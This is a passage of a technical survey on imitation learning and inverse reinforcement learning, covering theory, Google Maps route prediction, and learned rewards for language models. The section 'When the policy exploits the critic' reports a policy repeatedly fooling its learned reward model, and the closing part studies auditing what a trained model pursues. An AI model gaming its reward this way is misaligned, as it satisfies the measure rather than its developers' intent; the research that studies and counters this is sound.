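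A building with 1,000 doors illustrates the difficulty. A learner arrives at a random door and has to press one of two buttons, one of which opens a room with a prize. The learner knows that the prize is worth 1 but not which button opens the room, and the correct button differs from door to door. For each door, it has to either see what the expert does or press a button and see what happens. In Li and colleagues' case of a known reward, the learner needs no demonstrations, but it has to find the correct buttons entirely by trial.

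Viano and colleagues studied learning from the expert's *value function*, which is more informative than a reward but simpler than a policy. It gives the expected total reward after each action, so it would identify the right action in every state. Their algorithm, OVI, needs only a short list of candidate value functions, but the expert has to answer questions about states in the learner's own runs. They proved that with recordings alone, the number of runs needed can grow with the number of states, even when there are only two candidate value functions.

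In tests on four simple control tasks, the expert networks were 64 units wide and the learner networks were between 2 and 64 units wide. BC and DAgger both did well at full width but got worse as the learner networks shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with only two units. This suggests that copying becomes harder when the learner can't represent the expert's policy, as the theory predicts. OVI used the expert's answers, however, so its results don't show that a learner could do as well from fixed recordings alone.

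In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) present an adversarial algorithm that needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ demonstrations and $1/\epsilon$ trials, even for stochastic experts. Here $\epsilon$ limits a modified loss, which includes a penalty on large rewards and another for moving away from a reference policy. A learner can do well by this measure and still earn noticeably less than the expert, and Zhou and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict the larger lower bounds for the ordinary loss. Weakening the penalties in proportion to $\epsilon$ would limit the bias they introduce, but the bounds on demonstrations and trials would then both grow as $1/\epsilon^2$ again.

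### Recovering a reward from recordings alone

The discussion so far concerns how well the learner acts. To recover the reward, the learner must also know what would have happened if the expert had taken the actions it avoided.

The first analyses avoided this difficulty by assuming a simulator in which the learner can try any action in any state. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits Metelli and colleagues with the first study, in 2021, of how many samples it takes to estimate the feasible reward set. In 2023 they proved a lower bound for the simulator setting and, according to *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), built an algorithm, US-IRL, that matches it. Many applications have no such simulator, only a fixed set of recordings.

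A driver who always takes a 12-minute main road shows what goes wrong. Nobody has recorded a trip on the shortcut, which might take 8 minutes or 20. The table compares three possible goals by the total cost of the shortcut, in minutes, where the main road always costs 12:

| Driver's goal | Shortcut takes 8 | Shortcut takes 20 | Does the goal fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise travel time | 8 | 20 | Only if the shortcut is slow |
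| Also dislikes the shortcut, by 10 minutes | 18 | 30 | Yes, either way |
| Also likes the shortcut, by 15 minutes | −7 | 5 | No, either way |

One recorded trip on the shortcut, even by a different driver, would show whether the first goal fits, but a million more recordings of the main road would not.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved the general version of this in *Offline Inverse RL*. Unless the recordings cover every state and action, even unlimited data can't determine the feasible set. They propose learning two other sets, one that lies inside the feasible set and one that contains it. The inner set contains the rewards that fit no matter what the unrecorded actions do, such as the second goal in the table. The outer set contains the rewards that fit for at least one thing those actions could do, so it also includes the first goal. Their algorithm PIRLO allows for sampling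 error by shrinking its estimate of the inner set and enlarging its estimate of the outer one. With high probability, the true feasible set lies between these estimates, but this guarantee takes more data than their simpler algorithm needs.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give a more optimistic result for a narrower goal. They describe each feasible reward by a value for every state and a penalty for every action the expert avoids. Given those numbers, the dynamics determine the reward, so estimating the dynamics is enough to estimate the whole family of feasible rewards. Their algorithm lowers its reward estimate where the recordings contain little data on an action's consequences, so a planner that uses the estimate tends to avoid those actions.

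The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. But it also depends on how well the recordings cover the policy used to judge the learned reward. If that policy visits a state on 10% of its runs and the state appears in 1% of the recordings, the ratio is 10. If the state never appears in the recordings, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. Zhao and colleagues' second algorithm doesn't rely on existing recordings. It explores the environment and asks the expert what to do, which again requires trials.

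Lazzati and colleagues consider the coverage condition too demanding, because recordings of the expert's actions always allow at least one reward that is certain to fit. A reward of 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other makes the expert optimal under any dynamics. However, that reward only records the expert's policy. Other rewards in the inner set have a similar limitation. They have to fit even if an untried action leads to the best state, so they must either penalise untried actions or offer little gain from reaching a better state. Neither kind of reward gives an agent in a new environment much reason to take an untried action, even though it might be the right one there.

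## 2023–2026: Learned rewards in route planning and language models

Untried actions cause much less trouble when their results are known in advance. In route planning, a map shows where every turn leads, and in text generation, the result of adding a word is simply the existing text plus that word. People also produce enormous numbers of demonstrations in both settings just by driving and writing.

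### A cost for every road

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, tried to predict the route that travellers would choose between a given start and destination, as the Pittsburgh taxi study had. Their map covers the whole world and has 200 million states, compared with about 300,000 in Pittsburgh. The demonstrations are trips that Google Maps users made over two weeks, with 110 million for training and 10 million for testing. The average car trip is 9.7 kilometres and crosses about 100 road segments. All these travellers were using the app's navigation, so their routes probably reflect its recommendations at the time as well as their own preferences.

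The learned reward has two parts. A small neural network turns properties of a road, such as its predicted travel time, length, speed limit and surface, into a cost. A separate number for each link in the road network then raises or lowers that cost. These numbers make up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters.

Barnes and colleagues ruled out behavioural cloning (BC) without testing it, because a policy for reaching one destination doesn't work for another. In a table, a reward would need one entry for each turn from each road segment, while a policy would need that many entries for each of 200 million destinations. A cloned neural network would avoid the table, but it would have to run at every junction of every requested route. Google can instead compute the learned rewards once, store them, and use a fast search program to find each route. The study is good evidence that a reward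 is more practical when the destination keeps changing, but it doesn't show how many trips BC would have needed or how accurate it would have been.

### Making the planning affordable

Every demonstration has its own destination, so maximum-entropy IRL has to solve a new planning problem for each one. Several changes made this affordable:

- *Regions.* The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, in parallel.
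- *A smaller graph.* They merged road segments that have only one way onward and split up junctions with many exits. In one test, this made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on accuracy.
- *A better starting point.* The backward pass normally starts from the destination alone and works outwards. They started it from the cost of the best route from every place, which a standard route finder can compute quickly. Training became 16% faster.
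- *A limited horizon.* Their main algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), treats the traveller as soft-optimal for the next $H$ steps and assumes the best route after that. The first part takes a lot of computation and the second takes little.

RHIP includes three older methods as special cases, depending on its horizon $H$. It is maximum margin planning when $H = 0$, Bayesian IRL with a noisily rational expert when $H = 1$, and maximum-entropy IRL when $H$ has no limit. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many alternatives for the nearby part of a trip and only approximate the rest.

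A limited horizon also avoids a numerical problem. Drivers can go round in circles, so there are infinitely many routes between two places, and maximum-entropy IRL has to add up the weights of all of them. If every junction offers two ways onward and every segment costs $c$, there are $2^n$ routes of $n$ segments, each with weight $e^{-cn}$. The sum is finite only if $c$ is greater than $\ln 2$. Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition and saw training become unstable when the learned costs approached zero. Even with these savings, the worldwide model took as much computation as one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

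### How much the routes improved

Two of the routes compared involve no learning from trips. One is the fastest route, and the other is the best route after engineers had added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. An *exact match* means the recommended route is identical to the one the traveller took. *Overlap* is the number of road links the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either. All the figures are percentages, and the RHIP rows differ only in the form of the reward.

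| Method | Cars, 9 cities: exact match | Cars, 9 cities: overlap | Scooters and mopeds, 9 cities: exact match | Cars, worldwide: exact match | Cars, worldwide: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3 | 65.7 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 65.4 |
| Fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | 68.2 | 44.8 | 42.8 | 69.1 |
| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 45.5 | 69.7 | 49.4 | – | – |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.3 | 69.6 | 50.0 | – | – |
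| RHIP, neural network plus a number per link | 50.3 | 70.9 | 55.6 | 49.6 | 72.1 |

The main result is a 16–24% improvement in "route quality", meaning the relative increase in exact matches over the hand-tuned penalties. In absolute terms, exact matches rose by about 7 percentage points for cars worldwide and 11 for scooters and mopeds in nine cities. Overlap rose by only 3 points worldwide, so many of the routes that became exact matches had probably been close already. Both measures compare the recommendations with what people did, so they don't show whether people were happier with them.

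In the nine cities, more than half of the improvement for cars came from the separate numbers for each link. Some of these numbers correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to cancel the resulting penalty. This correction helps anyone who passes the gate, whatever their destination, but doesn't reveal what travellers want on other roads. The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less. For cars, RHIP's exact-match rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher than that of the next-best IRL method.

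IRL improved on a hand-written reward here but did not remove the need for one. People still designed much of the reward by choosing its features, and training started from the hand-tuned penalties. A separate system predicted the travel times, and specialists with at least five years of experience helped clean the data.

In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still called this the largest published real-world use of IRL that they knew of. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) has since described a different industrial use, at the payment company Ant International, where the demonstrators are fraudsters. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as switching cards but keeping the same device after the system has rejected a payment as risky. The method first trains a policy by BC, then improves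 it with the learned reward and a model of how the payment system responds. The policy generates examples of fraud for training detectors, and He and colleagues report that these examples help more than those from earlier methods.

### Fine-tuning as behavioural cloning

Language models write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is BC applied to language models, developers train a model on expert-written texts to make each token in them as probable as possible, given the text before it.

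Each action adds a token to the end of the text, so the dynamics are deterministic and known in advance. A trial requires only the computation to generate some text, so it can be reasonable to run many trials to save a few demonstrations.

However, a language model may learn less from these trials, because it can't delete what it has written and can at best correct itself later in the text. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason practice made little difference to accuracy in their experiments.

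They compared SFT with GAIL and with a new version of IQ-Learn. For each expert token, their IQ-Learn minimises

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\,\big[\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big]^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT objective. The expression in brackets is, up to scale, the reward that would make the model's policy soft-optimal, where $v$ is the soft value function. The second term therefore discourages extreme rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is exactly SFT. The next state $s'$ is always $s$ with one more token, so the transitions are known and the method needs only the expert's texts.

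On T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, IQ-Learn gave slightly better results than SFT on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and news summaries. Its answers were also more varied. A PaLM 2 model showed similar improvements in mathematics, summarising and translation. The advantage tended to be larger for longer texts and smaller training sets, as expected if errors compound. On the smallest set of news summaries, SFT's results began to get worse as training continued, but IQ-Learn's did not.

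IQ-Learn needed little more computation than SFT when the model didn't generate new text during training. For the smallest T5 model, one training step took 189 milliseconds with SFT, 196 with IQ-Learn and 451 with GAIL. Generating new text at each step added another 443 milliseconds and made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. GAIL worked on T5 only after the model had been trained with SFT, and it was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

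Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the learned reward tracked the quality of a model's output. For a version of IQ-Learn in which the model generated its own text during training, the reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard score for summaries and 0.43 with one for translations, but only 0.17 with whether a mathematics answer was correct. They suggest that the last correlation is low because correctness depends on one number at the end, while the reward is summed over the whole text. Training a model to maximise this reward would probably not improve its mathematics much.

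### Learning to reason from expert answers

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually train this ability by reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, which works for mathematics and programming but not for essays or poems. Expert answers to writing tasks like these are plentiful, but they rarely include the expert's reasoning. This makes BC difficult to apply, because the probability that a reasoning model gives the expert's answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many chains to compute. IRL needs a reward only for the final answer, and reinforcement learning then finds reasoning that leads to high-reward answers.

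Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, built a method of this kind called RARO, which resembles GAIL. One language model plays two roles:

1. As the *policy*, it reads a question, reasons and writes an answer.
2. As the *critic*, it sees this answer next to the expert's answer to the same question. It has to pick out the expert's or declare a tie.
3. The critic earns a reward of 1 for choosing correctly, and the policy earns 1 when the critic chooses wrongly. Both get partial credit for a tie.
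4. Reinforcement learning improves the model in both roles, and the steps repeat.

The tie option matters once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's. Without it, the critic would have to choose between equally good answers at random, which would provide no useful signal for training the policy.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models, which had not been trained to reason. The tasks were Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems; and poetry writing. For poetry, they used another language model, GPT-5, to judge how often the model's poem was better than the expert's.

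| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters: % correct | DeepMath, 7 billion: % correct | Poetry, 7 billion: % of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Probability of the expert's answer as reward | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Answer checker as reward | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO did much better than SFT with the same expert answers, and on Countdown it nearly matched training with a checker. The model learned to try a combination, check the result and try another if it was too high, which lets it recover from errors without deleting them. Part of the advantage over SFT comes from being allowed to reason, because SFT trained the models to answer immediately. The critic's task is also easier on the mathematics tests because it always has the expert's answer, so it can do some of a checker's work by comparing the two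 answers. The poetry result is more relevant to tasks without a checker, but it depends on GPT-5's judgment of the poems.

The third row of the table shows an alternative without a learned reward. The model reasons, and its reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the expert's answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward equal to that probability teaches a model nothing if the probability starts close to zero. Cai and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability and a related measure, and still got almost no improvement on Countdown.

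*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports less consistent gains from R-AIRL, a method based on adversarial IRL. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers after SFT, then with the learned reward, then with an answer checker.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.1 / 85.8 / 89.0 | 66.6 / 80.6 / 83.3 | 76.6 / 90.4 / 91.6 |
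| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 48.1 / 48.5 / 53.5 | 47.2 / 43.3 / 48.4 | 53.9 / 55.6 / 57.1 |
| MedReason (medicine) | 65.4 / 67.1 / 69.2 | 79.5 / 77.6 / 82.8 | 67.4 / 68.9 / 71.8 |

On school mathematics, the learned reward raised scores by 14 to 16 percentage points over SFT. On the other two tests, it made little difference for the Qwen models and lowered Llama's scores. A version that gave rewards at intervals lowered Llama's MMLU-Pro score further, to 36.6%. Training with the checker improved on SFT in all nine cases, so the models could still have improved on the two tests where the learned reward gave little or no benefit.

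### When the policy exploits the critic

Reinforcement learning can exploit mistakes in a learned reward just as it can in a hand-written one. In work by Cai and colleagues, the policy found a kind of answer that fooled the critic, then switched to another kind once the critic learned to recognise the first. If the critic trained only on recent answers, it stopped recognising the earlier kinds, so the policy could return to them and kept cycling through the same few strategies.

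To fix this, RARO keeps all the policy's past answers and draws half of the critic's training examples from them. On DeepMath with the smallest model, RARO got 41.3% of the answers right when it used past answers this way and 35.4% when it didn't. SFT got 35.7%, so without the past answers, the learned reward did not improve on SFT.

The store didn't make training fully stable. On the poetry task, the policy's and critic's rewards kept fluctuating, although the poems improved overall. RARO also needed more training steps on Countdown than reinforcement learning with a checker did, because the critic first has to learn to tell the answers apart before its output is useful.

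The reward the method has learned is also hard to identify. Cai and colleagues note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training, and that its written explanations don't provide a stable set of standards. The final critic is still useful. When the smallest model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose one through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%.

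### Why learn a reward first?

A learned reward comes from the same data that could have trained the policy directly, so it is puzzling that it helps at all. Neither the reward nor the text that the model generates during practice can add information about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Their experiments used people's comparisons between pairs of texts, but they argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations.

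Learning a reward provably makes no difference under two ideal conditions: the optimisation is exact, and each candidate reward is the log-probability that one of the candidate policies gives to a whole text. The result is similar to behavioural cloning being a special case of IRL.

Learning the reward first worked better in practice when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise online posts. They compared a two-stage method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The two-stage method fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, generated 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. Both methods started from the same model and used the same settings, and the reward model was as large as the policy. With GPT-4o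 as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

More practice text doesn't seem to be the reason, since nearly tripling the number of posts barely improved the results. Swamy and colleagues instead propose that a good reward is often simpler than a good policy. In their example of a maze, a learner only has to see that people prefer paths that reach the exit without going through walls to learn the reward, whereas learning the policy directly means finding out which way to go in every cell.

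The theorems that count candidate rewards and policies can't explain the advantage here, because the reward model and the policy were equally large. Swamy and colleagues suggest that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The reward model would then learn a simple reward, and reinforcement learning would have to search only the policies that are best for simple rewards.

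Two observations support this. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as larger ones. For networks of the same size, one that could score a whole summary at once also predicted new human judgements better than one that had to build its score from the probabilities of individual tokens, as DPO does.

They also tested two cases in which the advantage should disappear:

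- *Two-word summaries.* With so few decisions to make, the policy is hardly more complicated than the reward. The two-stage method improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
- *A reward that requires knowing the answer.* Here the score measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with a particular human-written one. A reward model would have to memorise the human summaries, and a model that had memorised them could simply write them out. The two-stage method gave no improvement, although further training with DPO raised the score slightly, so the models hadn't reached their limit.

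These results fit the explanation well, but they don't rule out others. For example, a two-word summary may leave little room for any method to do better. If the explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish with enough data, because the comparisons would then determine the right policy everywhere. In the experiments, however, the advantage stayed about the same as the data grew. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to having far too few comparisons, which is possible but leaves the prediction untested.

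If this is right, learned rewards should help most on long tasks whose results are easy to judge. R-AIRL may be an example, with large gains in school mathematics and small ones elsewhere, though nobody measured how complicated the rewards for those tests were.

### Recovering the reward of a trained model

IRL can also take a language model as the expert. Developers use a reward to train a model with human feedback, but outsiders see only the model's behavior, and it may have learned something other than what its developers intended. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct such a reward from a model's outputs.

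The researchers trained the models themselves so they could check the result. They used reinforcement learning to make four small language models, with 135 to 410 million parameters, less toxic, with the reward coming from a publicly available toxicity classifier. They then gave the original and retrained versions of each model the same prompts, producing 20,000 pairs of texts per model family. From these pairs, they used IRL methods to look for a reward that scores the retrained model's text above the original's.

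Standard IRL treats all these pairs alike. Patel and colleagues' *failure-aware IRL* gives extra weight to failures, the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second component of the reward trains only on the failures and must separate them more clearly. The algorithm can find the failures from the scores alone or with toxicity labels as well.

They compared the recovered rewards with the true one in two ways. The first measure, AUC, is the probability that a reward scores a random acceptable text above a random toxic one. The second is the distance between the recovered scores and the true ones after removing differences in scale and average. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would be about 1.4 apart. The table gives the results for the 410-million-parameter model.

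| Method | Max-margin: AUC | Max-margin: distance | Max-entropy: AUC | Max-entropy: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.894 | 0.686 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels | 0.904 | 0.669 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, from scores alone | 0.898 | 0.850 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels came closest to the true reward, but by their figures it was the furthest away. It was good at telling toxic texts from acceptable ones but got the sizes of the differences wrong, possibly because it forces apart the scores of texts that are about equally toxic. The researchers acknowledge that the method can treat a genuine tie as an error.

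They also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, and conclude that failure-aware IRL makes the reward less ambiguous. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because any reward that ranks all the pairs correctly, with no ties, still fits once it is multiplied by a large enough number. The multiplication satisfies any required margin without changing how the reward ranks texts.

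In the most practical check, Patel and colleagues retrained an original model with the true reward and with each recovered reward. About 4% of the model's outputs were toxic after training with the true reward, compared with 6% for the reward from failure-aware IRL and 9% for the reward from standard IRL. At least on this task, the recovered rewards had much of the true reward's effect.

In some cases an auditor may not need IRL. Developers usually penalise a model during reinforcement learning for moving away from the original version, as Patel and colleagues did. If training succeeds completely, the new model's probability for text $a$ after prompt $q$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(a,q)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

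$$r(a,q) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid q)} + c(q),$$

where $c(q)$ is the same for every answer to the same prompt. If training makes one answer four times as probable and leaves another unchanged, the first has a reward that is higher by $\beta \ln 4$. But this requires access to both models' probabilities, and real training stops short of the ideal. The formula also gives a score for each text without explaining what the high-scoring texts have in common.

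An unexpected goal would be harder to find than the one in the detoxification test. Patel and colleagues knew the models had learned to avoid toxic language, so they chose prompts that tend to provoke it. An auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned to pursue wouldn't know which prompts to use, and many rewards would fit the model's answers to the wrong prompts.
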